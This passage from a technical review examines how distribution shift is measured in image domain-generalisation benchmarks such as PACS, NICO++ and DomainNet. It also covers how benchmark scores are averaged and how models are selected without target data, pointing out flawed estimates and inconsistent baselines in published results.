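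$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1,h_2}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim S}\big(h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)\big) - \Pr_{x\sim T}\big(h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)\big)\Big|.$$

This version of the formula uses a loss of 1 when the two classifiers disagree and 0 when they agree. If photographs and sketches look nothing alike, we can easily construct two classifiers that always agree on photographs and never agree on sketches, so $M_{\text{cov}}$ is 1. If source and target have the same distribution, $M_{\text{cov}}$ is 0 because any two classifiers disagree equally often on both. When $h_1$ and $h_2$ can be any functions, the formula reduces to $\tfrac12\int |p_S(x)-p_T(x)|\,dx$, half the total absolute difference between the source and target densities.

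For concept shift, let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the labelling rules of the source and the target. The measure is the share of images that the two rules label differently. This share depends on whether one counts source images or target images, so Zhang and colleagues report both the smaller and the larger value:

$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min},\,M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} = \min,\max\Big\{\Pr_{x\sim S}\big(f_S(x)\neq f_T(x)\big),\ \Pr_{x\sim T}\big(f_S(x)\neq f_T(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

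| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller value | Concept shift, larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.338 ± 0.031 | 0.152 | 0.192 |
| PACS | 0.325 ± 0.053 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 ± 0.041 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 ± 0.049 | 0.353 | 0.505 |

NICO++ has the highest covariate shift in the table, but its lead over PACS and DomainNet is well within the margins of error. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that a change of background can be as strong as a change of style. They give more emphasis to concept shift, which is far lower in NICO++ than in the other datasets.

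#### What the estimates really capture

The concept-shift figure for PACS can't be taken literally, because it would mean that the labelling rules of source and target disagree on more than half the images in one of the two domains. People labelled both domains, and they label a drawn horse as a horse, just as they do a photographed one.

Zhang and colleagues estimated concept shift, the change in labelling rule between domains, by training one network on the source and another on the target and treating each network's predictions as the rule for its domain. A network trained on photographs will misclassify many sketches, and each mistake counts as a change of labelling rule. The measure is therefore close to cross-domain error, and it rises with covariate shift, which it was meant to exclude. Their figures for iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras, show the same problem. Its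 concept shift is 0.569, higher than that of PACS, although the correct species label for an animal doesn't depend on the camera site.

The covariate-shift estimates, by contrast, are probably too low. Zhang and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks from scratch to agree on images from one side of the source-target split and disagree on images from the other, using two random domains per side and five random classes. The estimate is only as large as the gap in agreement these networks produce. A value of 0.325 corresponds to telling source images from target images with about 66% accuracy, and a person can do better than that on PACS.

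The errors matter because Zhang and colleagues use the measures to bound the accuracy of any classifier. If $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are a classifier's error rates on source and target, they prove that

$$M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_S \;\le\; \varepsilon_T \;\le\; \varepsilon_S + M_{\text{cov}} + M_{\text{cpt}}^{\min}.$$

With the PACS estimates, the left-hand inequality means the source and target errors must add up to at least 0.537 − 0.325, or about 21%. For NICO++ the same difference is negative, so there is no such limit, which Zhang and colleagues count as a major advantage.

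However, at least one model does better than the supposed limit on PACS. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions, can classify pictures given only the class names. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that its ViT-B/32 version, without training on PACS, scores 95.2% on the art paintings, 96.7% on cartoons, 99.5% on photographs and 83.3% on sketches. For any split of the four domains into two sources and two targets, the average source error and the average target error add up to less than 13%. The theorem is correct, so the estimates must be wrong. The true concept shift in PACS is presumably small, as one would expect.

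NICO++ may still have less concept shift than the others, but these figures are poor evidence for it. They more plausibly show that a network trained from scratch on photographs performs much better on other photographs than on drawings.

### Diversity and correlation shift in OoD-Bench

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift between training and target data that can mislead a classifier. In *diversity shift*, the target contains features absent from training, such as pencil lines when the training images are all photographs. In *correlation shift*, the same feature appears with different classes, such as grass behind dogs in training and behind cows in the target.

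They start from the features of an image that do not determine its label, such as colour or background. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be how often a value $z$ of these features occurs in the training and test data. The set $\mathcal{S}$ holds the values that occur on only one side, and $\mathcal{T}$ holds those that occur on both but go with different labels. The two shifts are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

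$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare on either side.

An example of diversity shift is a training set entirely in colour and a test set of black lines on white. No value occurs in both sets, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0. The usual example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, in which the digits are red or green. Colour predicts the label in training, but the relation flips in the test. Suppose there are two labels, both colours are equally common, and red goes with the first label 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test, while green does the reverse. Each colour then contributes $0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$ to the integral, so $D_{\text{cor}}$ is half the total of 1.6, or 0.8. $D_{\text{div}}$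 is 0 because both colours occur in both sets.

Correlation shift differs from concept shift. The relation between the label and the colour changes, but the relation between the label and the whole image stays the same, so someone who reads the digit and ignores the colour can use one rule in every domain. Diversity shift is close to covariate shift. By the formula above it looks like a special case of it, since making grass twice as common is a covariate shift but adds nothing to $D_{\text{div}}$. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) instead calls diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift.

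Ye and colleagues estimate the two numbers by training a network to tell training images from test images, given the image and its label. They then estimate the density of the training images and of the test images in the network's feature space, and separate the regions where one density is near zero from those where neither is. Diversity shift dominates in PACS and Office-Home, while correlation shift does in Colored MNIST and, more surprisingly, in NICO, the predecessor of NICO++. Most of the datasets they examined have a lot of one shift and little of the other. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) repeats this finding and adds that most available datasets have diversity shift.

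In multi-source experiments, Ye and colleagues found that most specialised methods beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets. Success on PACS is therefore little reason to expect success when a misleading correlation between background and class reverses between training and test.

Zhang and colleagues object that this measure assumes identical labelling rules and no label shift, and that it may be impossible to separate the features that determine the label from the rest. Ye and colleagues had already addressed label shift by noting that one can reweight the images to make class frequencies equal. They also report that different network designs give similar estimates.

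That stability is only partly reassuring, because all those networks learned to distinguish training images from test images. If all the test images and none of the training images had a faint watermark, such a network could easily detect it and the diversity shift would be close to 1, but an ordinary classifier might ignore the watermark and lose no accuracy. Diversity shift therefore measures how much the data differ, but not necessarily how much the difference reduces accuracy.

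NICO++, which is newer than OoD-Bench, allows some control over correlation shift. When grass is the single source domain, every training image contains grass, so grass cannot be a clue to the label. In the multi-source test that gives each class its own training domains, a background can appear with one class in training and another in the test. In this test, ERM scored 10.4 points below a network trained on target data, compared with 8.2 points below in a version without such links (ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, 2022). The two versions also differ in other ways, so the 2.2-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of misleading backgrounds.

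### How separate the domains are for a large model

Son and colleagues suspected that standard benchmarks had become too easy for models like CLIP, and analysed how far apart the domains are. They used a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a network designed to be less certain about images whose features lie far from those it was fitted to. It gives an out-of-distribution score that is higher for less familiar images. They calculated the scores between pairs of domains and reduced the results to two dimensions for plotting. Domains from the same benchmark formed tight clusters, so Son and colleagues conclude that they are not well separated.

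The clusters are good evidence that PACS sketches are closer to PACS photographs than to a set of wildlife photographs. But that could be because both PACS domains contain dogs, horses and guitars, since a network trained to recognise objects will place images with similar contents near each other, whatever their style. The plot compares distances within a benchmark with distances between benchmarks, so a shift that looks small in the plot may still be large enough to cause errors.

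Their other results also suggest caution. They scored how unfamiliar 33 datasets are relative to ImageNet, with 100 as the least familiar, by averaging a score for the images and a score for the class names. The four domains of Office-Home all fall between 56.0 and 58.5. Product photographs score highest and clipart lowest, so by this measure clipart is the most like ImageNet. Yet CLIP without fine-tuning classifies 85.9% of the product photographs correctly and only 61.4% of the clipart. Across the 33 datasets, the image score alone had almost no correlation (−0.10) with CLIP's results after fine-tuning on ImageNet, while the average of the two scores had a correlation of −0.76. New class names therefore account for much of the difficulty in that comparison, and the four benchmarks exclude them.

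CLIP's accuracies are better evidence that the shifts have shrunk. In PACS, CLIP does almost as well on cartoons and paintings as on photographs, but its accuracy is still 16 points lower on sketches. In Office-Home, its accuracy is still 25 points lower on clipart than on real-world photographs.

### Why the size depends on the features

A shift can be large in pixels and small in features. Let $\phi$ be the function that turns an image into features, and let $d$ be half the total difference between two densities, as in the covariate-shift formula. For any $\phi$,

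$$d\big(\phi(P_S),\,\phi(P_T)\big) \le d(P_S,\,P_T).$$

Computing features can remove differences between domains but cannot create them. Photographs and sketches hardly overlap in pixel space, so the right-hand side is close to 1. If $\phi$ gives only the object's correct class, and the class frequencies match across the two domains, the left-hand side is 0. The measured shift between the same two domains can therefore be almost any size, depending on which network computes the features.

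Li and colleagues, using a pretrained network, found a drop half as large on VLCS as on PACS. They also cite earlier work showing that the shifts in VLCS became much smaller when researchers replaced hand-designed features with those of deep networks. Zhang and colleagues, who trained their networks from scratch, measured nearly the same concept shift in VLCS (0.523) and PACS (0.537). Pretraining on ImageNet had probably already taught Li and colleagues' network to ignore most of the differences between photo collections.

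The measured size of a shift depends on the model as well as the images, even when the backbones are similar. On one split of NICO++, with sand, winter, outdoor and dark as the targets, a ResNet-18 trained with ERM on other domains scored 15.3 points lower than one trained on target data. For a ResNet-50 on the same images, the gap was 11.5 points. These 2022 results are for multi-source training, with both backbones pretrained on ImageNet.

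In a more drastic example, Son and colleagues altered CLIP so that it could no longer tell DomainNet images from random noise, while training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Its accuracy on PACS photographs stayed at 99.5%, but it fell slightly on cartoons, from 96.7% to 94.6%, and sharply on sketches, from 83.3% to 30.0%. The procedure may have damaged the model in other ways, but it clearly made the shift from photographs to sketches much larger, even though the test images were the same.

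Human judgement is not a reliable guide to the size of a shift. People can hardly see any difference between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a second test set for it, but networks do worse on the second set. Ye and colleagues estimate that ImageNet-V2 has a noticeable correlation shift.

So saying that PACS has a large shift is incomplete without specifying the network used to measure it. With a single source domain, the relevant features are those the classifier has after training on that source, so the size of the shift depends partly on the training method.

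### Types of shift in each dataset

Researchers also need to know which kinds of shift a dataset contains. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) shows one way to separate them when every image is labelled with a class and another attribute, such as hair colour in portraits. It defines label shift as an imbalance between the classes in the training data, covariate shift as an imbalance in the attribute, and spurious correlation as the share of training images in which class and attribute go together. The four object datasets have few labels besides class and domain, so the entries below are partly judgements based on how the images were chosen.

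| Type of shift | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | main shift | main shift | main shift | none intended |
| Context (surroundings) | side effect of style | product against real-world photographs | side effect of style | main shift |
| Sensor (type of camera) | not separated | not separated | not separated | not separated, though light varies |
| Geography | not separated | not separated | not separated | not separated |
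| Time | not separated | not separated | not separated | season only |
| Class frequency | present, unplanned | present, unplanned | strong, unplanned | present, partly limited by a minimum count |
| Spurious correlation | minor, by OoD-Bench | minor, by OoD-Bench | not a design aim | optional, in the multi-source test with class-specific domains |
| New classes | none | none | none | none |

The photographs in these datasets surely come from many cameras, countries and years, but they are mixed together within each domain, so the scores don't measure the effect of changing any one of these. Measuring that takes other data, such as images from different hospitals or wildlife cameras. *ODP-Bench* (2025) includes 29 datasets for this reason, among them ImageNet-C for artificial damage to images and Waterbirds for performance on subgroups.

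## How the score is calculated and what the average hides

Papers usually give a PACS score as one percentage, which is the average of three to twelve accuracies, each for one source and one target. Papers differ in which accuracies they average, and a large gain on a single target can raise the average by many points.

### The protocol step by step

1. Choose a source domain and split its images into a training part and a validation part. In PACS the official split keeps 10% of the 1,670 photographs for validation, which leaves about 1,500 for training.
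2. Train a classifier on the training part, nearly always by fine-tuning a backbone pretrained on ImageNet.
3. Test the same classifier on every other domain, without adjusting it in between, and record the share of correct labels on each.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds and average the results. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the images.
5. Average over the targets, giving each domain equal weight.
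6. In some papers, repeat everything with each of the other domains as the source and average over the sources too.

Let $A_{S\to T}$ be the accuracy on target $T$ after training on source $S$. With $K$ domains, the score for one source and the score over all sources are

$$\bar A_S = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{T\neq S} A_{S\to T}, \qquad \bar A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{S}\bar A_S .$$

PACS has four domains, so $\bar A_S$ is an average of three accuracies and $\bar A$ an average of twelve.

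### Two different PACS scores

Some papers train only on the photographs in PACS and report the average accuracy over the other three domains. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) does this in its main PACS experiments. Other papers, such as *PAPT++*, use each domain as the source in turn. Efthymiadis and colleagues also report results of this second kind in an appendix, so readers can compare the two scores for the same methods. The table gives the accuracy for each source, averaged over its three targets (ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, 2024). Their own method trains on edge maps (black-and-white outlines of the images) as well as on the images themselves.

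| Source | ERM | Edge-map method |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 68.80 | 80.67 |
| Cartoon | 70.00 | 76.53 |
| Photo | 38.90 | 65.85 |
| Sketch | 39.40 | 58.41 |
| Average over sources | 54.30 | 70.37 |

ERM scores 38.9% with photographs as the only source and 54.3% when averaged over all four choices of source. Someone who took the first figure from one paper and the second from another would see a 15-point improvement where there is none. Subtracting a constant doesn't correct for this, because the difference is 15.4 points for ERM but only 4.5 for the edge-map method.

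In PACS, classifiers trained on photographs score low partly because their targets are harder. Their average leaves out photographs, which are probably the easiest target for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Classifiers trained on any of the other three domains are tested on photographs, which raises their average.

Efthymiadis and colleagues consider the version with all four sources invalid for pretrained networks, though they would accept it for networks trained from scratch. They report it only because other papers do. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on cartoons has already trained on photographs, so photographs are not an unseen domain for it.

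They do this on NICO++, using six of the common domains in turn as the source and training a ResNet-18 from random weights. ERM's accuracy averages 23.8% over 60 classes. In the multi-source experiments of Zhang and colleagues, ERM with a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 77.4% on NICO++. The two accuracies are not directly comparable because the experiments differ in the number of source domains, the network and its starting weights.

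A "single" source can combine data from several places. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, Efthymiadis and colleagues pool the images from three hospitals into one source and test on the other two.

### A worked example

The next table shows the accuracy on each target domain for some of the methods that Efthymiadis and colleagues (2024) compare, using photographs as the only source and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. SagNet, XDED and ITTA are earlier methods. ITTA also adapts the network during testing, so its task isn't strictly the same. The last three columns summarise the three accuracies in different ways. The weighted mean counts every image equally, so sketches, the largest domain, have the most weight.

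| Method | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean | Weighted mean | Worst target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.10 | 23.60 | 29.10 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 23.60 |
| SagNet | 69.80 | 35.10 | 40.70 | 48.5 | 46.3 | 35.10 |
| XDED | 71.40 | 54.30 | 51.50 | 59.1 | 57.2 | 51.50 |
| ITTA | 66.50 | 52.20 | 63.80 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 52.20 |
| Edge-map method | 67.97 | 54.45 | 74.13 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 54.45 |

The edge-map method gains 3.87 points over ERM on art, 30.85 on cartoons and 45.03 on sketches, an average of 26.6. Sketches account for 56% of the total gain and art for only 5%, so "27 points better on PACS" is accurate as an average but describes the three targets poorly. A museum that wants to classify paintings should expect a gain of about four points over ERM, and would do better with XDED or SagNet, which are both more accurate on art.

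Sketches also account for most of the gain in other experiments by Efthymiadis and colleagues. Their share is 61% with AlexNet on PACS and 65% with a ResNet-18 trained on photographs from Mini-DomainNet. SagNet's gain on Mini-DomainNet depends even more on sketches. It averages 2.8 points above ERM, but it is 7.5 points better on sketches and 0.9 points worse on clipart.

Weighting by image count lowers the ERM score from 38.9% to 36.2% and raises the edge-map method's from 65.5% to 67.1%, so the gain grows from 26.6 to 30.9 points. Weighting domains equally makes one painting count almost twice as much as one sketch, while weighting by image count makes the result depend on how many sketches Li and colleagues happened to collect. Neither weighting is the correct one, but equal weighting seems slightly better because the number of images in a domain is a poor guide to how often a user will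 encounter that kind of image.

The printed average for the edge-map method is 65.85, but the mean of the three printed accuracies is 65.52, and rounding can't explain a gap of 0.33 points. A chart in the same paper shows 65.5, which agrees with the three accuracies. In the supplement to the version published in 2025, Efthymiadis and colleagues again give 65.85 for the photo source, in two tables. Perhaps the average and the individual accuracies come from different sets of runs. The gap doesn't change the ranking, but it is about half the size of some improvements reported on these datasets.

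### Three domains are a small sample

Users of a classifier seldom care about PACS itself. They want to know how it will do on the next kind of image. Suppose, then, that art, cartoon and sketch were a random sample from all the domains a user might meet. The mean gain is $\bar g = 26.6$ points and the standard deviation of the three gains is $s = 20.9$. The usual 95% interval for the average gain over all such domains is

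$$\bar g \pm t_{0.975,\,2}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}} \;=\; 26.6 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{20.9}{\sqrt{3}} \;\approx\; 26.6 \pm 52,$$

or roughly −25 to 79. The factor 4.30 comes from the t-distribution and is large because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. An interval for the gain on one new domain would be twice as wide again.

Efthymiadis and colleagues print ±0.5 beside their average, from 30 training runs. This is a measure of something else. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, write the gain on domain $d$ in run $r$ as

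$$g_{d,r} = \mu + \delta_d + \varepsilon_{d,r},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gain over all domains, $\delta_d$ is the amount by which domain $d$ differs from that average, and $\varepsilon_{d,r}$ is the luck of one run. If these vary independently, with variances $\sigma_\delta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the mean over $D$ domains and $R$ runs has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{DR}.$$

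More runs reduce only the second term, which is already tiny here, so even with 3,000 runs the interval would still be about ±52. Only more domains would help. If the gains had the same spread, five targets would give an interval of about ±26 and nine about ±16, which is a good reason to test on a dataset with as many domains as NICO++. Using each PACS domain in turn as the source helps less than it seems to, because the twelve accuracies still come from only four domains.

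The limited number of test images also adds uncertainty. For an accuracy of 68% on 2,048 paintings, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2 points. That is several times the spread between runs, but small compared with the differences between domains.

The interval of −25 to 79 shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula assumes that the domains are a random sample and that gains follow a bell curve. Li and colleagues chose the PACS domains to be very different from one another, and nobody has defined the population they are supposed to represent. Even a perfect classifier would gain only 61 points over ERM on these three targets, so the top of the interval is impossible. Three targets are weak evidence even without the bell curve assumption. If each target were a fair coin toss between two equally good methods, the new one would win on all three one time in eight.

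A simpler check, which needs no assumptions about sampling, is to recompute the mean gain with one target left out at a time. The gain is 17.4 points without sketches, 24.5 without cartoons and 37.9 without art. The edge-map method is clearly better than this ERM baseline on PACS, but how much better depends heavily on which domains are in the test.

### Baselines that disagree

In the same set of PACS results from Efthymiadis and colleagues, the ERM baseline oddly scores 46.39% with AlexNet, a network from 2012, but only 38.90% with ResNet-18, which is newer and much better on ImageNet. The accuracies on individual target domains are more informative than the averages.

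| ERM, trained on photographs | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, in the comparison with other methods | 54.43 | 42.74 | 42.02 | 46.39 |
| AlexNet, run by Efthymiadis and colleagues | 54.30 | 37.27 | 38.80 | 43.46 |
| ResNet-18, in the comparison with other methods | 64.10 | 23.60 | 29.10 | 38.90 |
| ResNet-18, in *PAPT++* | not given | not given | not given | 33.65 |

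ResNet-18 scores about 10 points higher than AlexNet on art but 19 points lower on cartoons. Its 23.6% accuracy on cartoons is not far above the 14% that random guessing would give with seven classes.

The two baselines in the comparison probably come from different earlier papers. Efthymiadis and colleagues say that they use published results where these exist, and they don't mark either PACS baseline as their own run. The numbers also look copied. All three ResNet-18 accuracies for ERM end in a zero, as do those for SagNet, XDED and ITTA, so someone seems to have added a zero to results with one decimal. The AlexNet figures have two real decimals, and they differ from those of the AlexNet baseline that Efthymiadis and colleagues trained themselves. On cartoons, the difference is 5.5 points. Two groups with different training code can easily get different results from the same baseline method.

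Poor tuning could account for much of the 5.25-point gap between the two ResNet-18 baselines. Efthymiadis and colleagues varied only the learning rate (the size of each training step) for a version of their own method on PACS. The rate that did best on the target domains gave accuracy there 4.6 points higher than the rate that did best on held-out photographs.

There may also be a real difference between the backbones. ResNet-18, unlike AlexNet, uses batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages stored during training. Averages from photographs may suit paintings much better than sketches. But on Mini-DomainNet, where Efthymiadis and colleagues trained both backbones themselves, ERM scored 47.6% with ResNet-18 and 39.8% with AlexNet. So ResNet-18 isn't worse at this task in general, although Mini-DomainNet has about 58,000 training photographs and PACS only 1,500. The most likely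 explanation is that the ResNet-18 baseline for PACS is too low. Training both backbones on PACS with the same code and the same amount of tuning would show whether it is.

The reported gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The edge-map method scores similarly with ResNet-18 (65.5%) and AlexNet (61.0%), but its gain over the copied baseline is 26.6 points with ResNet-18 and 14.6 with AlexNet. Over the ResNet-18 baseline in *PAPT++*, the gain would be 31.9 points. On cartoons, the gain falls from 31 points with ResNet-18 to 8 with AlexNet, mostly because AlexNet's baseline is much higher.

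#### Swapped columns

Researchers can also assign a score to the wrong source domain when they copy it from another paper. For progressive random convolutions, Efthymiadis and colleagues report 62.89% with photographs as the source and 57.11% with sketches, while *PAPT++* gives the same two numbers the other way round. The two papers differ in the same way on meta-causal learning, for which Efthymiadis and colleagues also report two different scores with photographs as the source, 59.60% in their main results and 62.55% in the appendix. Somebody probably copied a table whose columns were in a different order.

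The average over all four sources doesn't reveal this kind of mistake, because swapping two numbers leaves it unchanged. But the mistake affects how far the edge-map method leads on the photo source. If 62.89% is correct, the method is 2.6 points ahead of the best earlier method in the comparison. If 57.11% is correct, the best earlier method is ITTA and the lead is 4.7 points.

A careful baseline can also change the ranking of methods. In multi-source experiments, *ERM++* (Teterwak et al., 2025) found that an improved version of plain training beat all the leading specialised methods on the datasets in DomainBed, a standard test suite that includes PACS and Office-Home.

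### Which direction matters

Transfer between two domains can be easier in one direction than the other. A distance measure such as the covariate shift in NICO++ gives the same value from photographs to sketches as from sketches to photographs, but accuracy can differ a great deal. Averages by source are not enough to show this difference, because each source has a different set of targets. It only shows in the accuracy in each direction for the same pair of domains.

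Li and colleagues described photographs as the least useful target when discussing uDICA, an older method that learns features on which the source domains look alike. In their 2017 multi-source experiments, uDICA averaged 68.0% on PACS, compared with 67.0% for AlexNet fine-tuned on the pooled sources, both with ImageNet pretraining. But uDICA scored 91.8% on photographs, probably because it used fixed features that an ImageNet network had learned from photographs. Its advantage disappears when the photo target is excluded, with averages of 60.1% for uDICA and 60.2% for the fine-tuned AlexNet.

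When each of the four PACS domains is used in turn as the only source, the score is the average of twelve accuracies. Three are for transfer from art to photographs, the least useful direction. Only three are for transfer from photographs to art, which PACS was built to test. The other six are for transfer between kinds of art (paintings, cartoons and sketches).

The choice of source can decide which method comes first. *PAPT++* lists 22 methods on PACS (single-source, ResNet-18, 2026). Its own method, which adds images from a text-to-image generator to the training data, has the highest average, at 73.4%. That is 0.7 points above its predecessor PAPT and 1.5 above ProMEA, the best method from another team. PAPT++ scores 82.2% with sketches as the source, about 20 points above ProMEA, but it ranks sixth with photographs and sixteenth with art. Without the sketch source, ProMEA averages 75.0%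 and PAPT++ 70.5%.

PAPT++ is therefore a strong choice for the few people who have only labelled sketches and want to classify other kinds of image. For someone with photographs, the relevant results are those with photographs as the source, preferably on the particular target they care about.

### Alternatives to the average

The worst-target accuracy, $\min_T A_{S\to T}$, is closer to the worst-case goal of Volpi and colleagues. A method can't raise it by improving on sketches if cartoons are its worst target. In the photo-source results above, the edge-map method is 4.7 points ahead of ITTA on average but only 2.3 points ahead in worst-target accuracy. The five methods rank in the same order by mean, weighted mean and worst target, so the choice of summary affects only the margins here.

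The worst-target score is the accuracy on a single domain, the one where the classifier does worst, so label errors and chance variation in that domain aren't averaged out. Adding a domain to the dataset can lower the score but never raise it. On DomainNet, a classifier trained on photographs would usually do worst on quickdraw, so the score would mostly measure how well methods recognise doodles made of a few strokes.

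Class frequencies have a similar effect within each domain. In DomainNet's painting domain, nails count almost twice as much towards accuracy as apples because there are more paintings of nails. Averaging the per-class accuracies would remove this imbalance but make the score noisier when some classes have few images.

A single number can't replace the separate accuracies, which take up very little space. PACS has only three for one source and twelve for all four. If a paper prints them all, with the baseline run in the same code, readers can calculate whatever summary they need.

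### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts only whether the label with the highest probability is correct. It ignores how high that probability was, and for many uses this matters almost as much. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right on about 70% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.7. The usual measure of failure sorts the $n$ test images into groups by the probability of the chosen label and calculates

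$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where group $b$ has $n_b$ images, accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and average probability $\mathrm{conf}(b)$. This is the *expected calibration error*. Suppose two classifiers both label 65% of sketches correctly, and one always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.65 while the other always gives 0.95. Their calibration errors are 0 and 0.30, but their benchmark scores are identical.

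A network that is well calibrated on the source domain may be poorly calibrated on a target domain. For example, it could classify 95% of photographs correctly with an average confidence of 0.95, but only 30% of sketches correctly with the same average confidence, so its user would have no warning that accuracy had dropped.

Good calibration isn't enough to show which labels are wrong. In the example above, the classifier that always gives 0.65 is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are useless for picking out mistakes. If a person checks the 35% of images with the lowest probabilities and corrects any wrong labels, accuracy rises from 65% to 100% when all the mistakes are among them. If the probabilities are unrelated to the mistakes, checking the same number of images raises accuracy to only about 77%.

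Because all the domains share a label set, the benchmarks also leave out images that belong to none of the classes. A detector for such images gives every image an unfamiliarity score. A common measure of its performance is how often a random image from outside the classes gets a higher score than a random image from inside them. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

Detecting classes that were absent from training is harder when the domain also changes. A detector trained on photographs that include dogs but not lamps should accept a sketch of a dog and reject a photograph of a lamp. One that only flags unusual-looking images would reject the sketch and accept the lamp, because the lamp photograph looks more like the training images. Researchers could test this with the existing datasets by leaving one class out of training. For example, they could train on photographs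 of six PACS classes and test on sketches of all seven.

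## How a model is chosen without target data

Researchers usually train many networks with different settings, keep the one that does best on some set of labelled images, and report its accuracy on the target domain. If those labelled images come from the target domain, the reported score applies to a user who has labelled target data, which the task assumes is unavailable.

### How the choice affects the score

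Even ERM needs a learning rate, a number of passes through the data (*epochs*) and an augmentation strength. Specialised methods add more settings. *PAPT++*, for example, needs one weight for the variety of its generated images and another for their difficulty, as well as a number of images per class and a number of rounds of generation.

Let $\lambda$ stand for all the settings, $h_\lambda$ for the network trained with them, and $V$ for the accuracy used to choose between networks. The choice and the reported score are

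$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda V(h_\lambda), \qquad \text{score} = A_T(h_{\lambda^*}).$$

Changing $V$ can change the score even if the trained networks stay exactly the same.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) report that the images used to choose a method's settings strongly affected results on Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label differs between domains. They compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features on which the same final classifier works best in every source domain. When they chose the settings on source images, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they chose them on target images, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Both comparisons drew on the same random search, using multiple source domains and a small network.

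"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, which needs an assumption about how the target relates to the source. It therefore treats a method without a rule for choosing its settings as incomplete.

### Three selection rules

In **source validation**, researchers hold back part of the source data and keep the network with the highest accuracy on that part. With several sources, they pool the held-back images. This assumes that source and target are similar enough that a network that does better on one will also do better on the other. That is doubtful in single-source generalisation, because the target differs from the source by design.

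**Leave-one-domain-out validation** imitates the real test. With $K$ source domains, one trains $K$ networks with the same settings, each without one of the sources, and tests each network on the source it lacked:

$$V(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k\big(h_\lambda^{(-k)}\big),$$

where $h_\lambda^{(-k)}$ is the network trained without domain $k$. The settings with the highest average win, and a final network trains on all $K$ domains with those settings. This assumes that the sources and the target are draws from the same population of domains.

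With one source, $K$ is 1, and leaving out the only domain leaves nothing to train on. One could divide the source into smaller domains, but separating the PACS photographs by the collection they came from, for example, would test only transfer between photo collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention a proposal by Krueger and colleagues to choose settings on all the domains of a different dataset. One could tune on PACS, for example, and then train on a single Office-Home domain without further tuning, but this works only if the same settings suit both datasets.

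**Oracle selection** chooses a model using labelled images from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid benchmarking method, but they report it for comparison, with limits. Each method may try only 20 settings, and every network trains for the same number of steps, which prevents stopping when target accuracy peaks.

The number of settings needs a limit because trying more of them raises the best score by chance. Suppose all the settings are equally good and target accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 networks will on average be about 1.9 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above it. The selected network is better on this target, but a user without target labels could not have identified it. A method can therefore gain a point or two under oracle selection just because its inventors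 tried more settings.

### DomainBed and tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite to compare methods under equal conditions. The 2020 version includes PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, VLCS, Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST and Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations. Every test is multi-source. For all the datasets except the two based on MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale.

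*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight specialised methods. DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD train the network to produce features with similar distributions in every source domain. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain. Group DRO gives more weight to source domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG simulates a move to a new domain during training.

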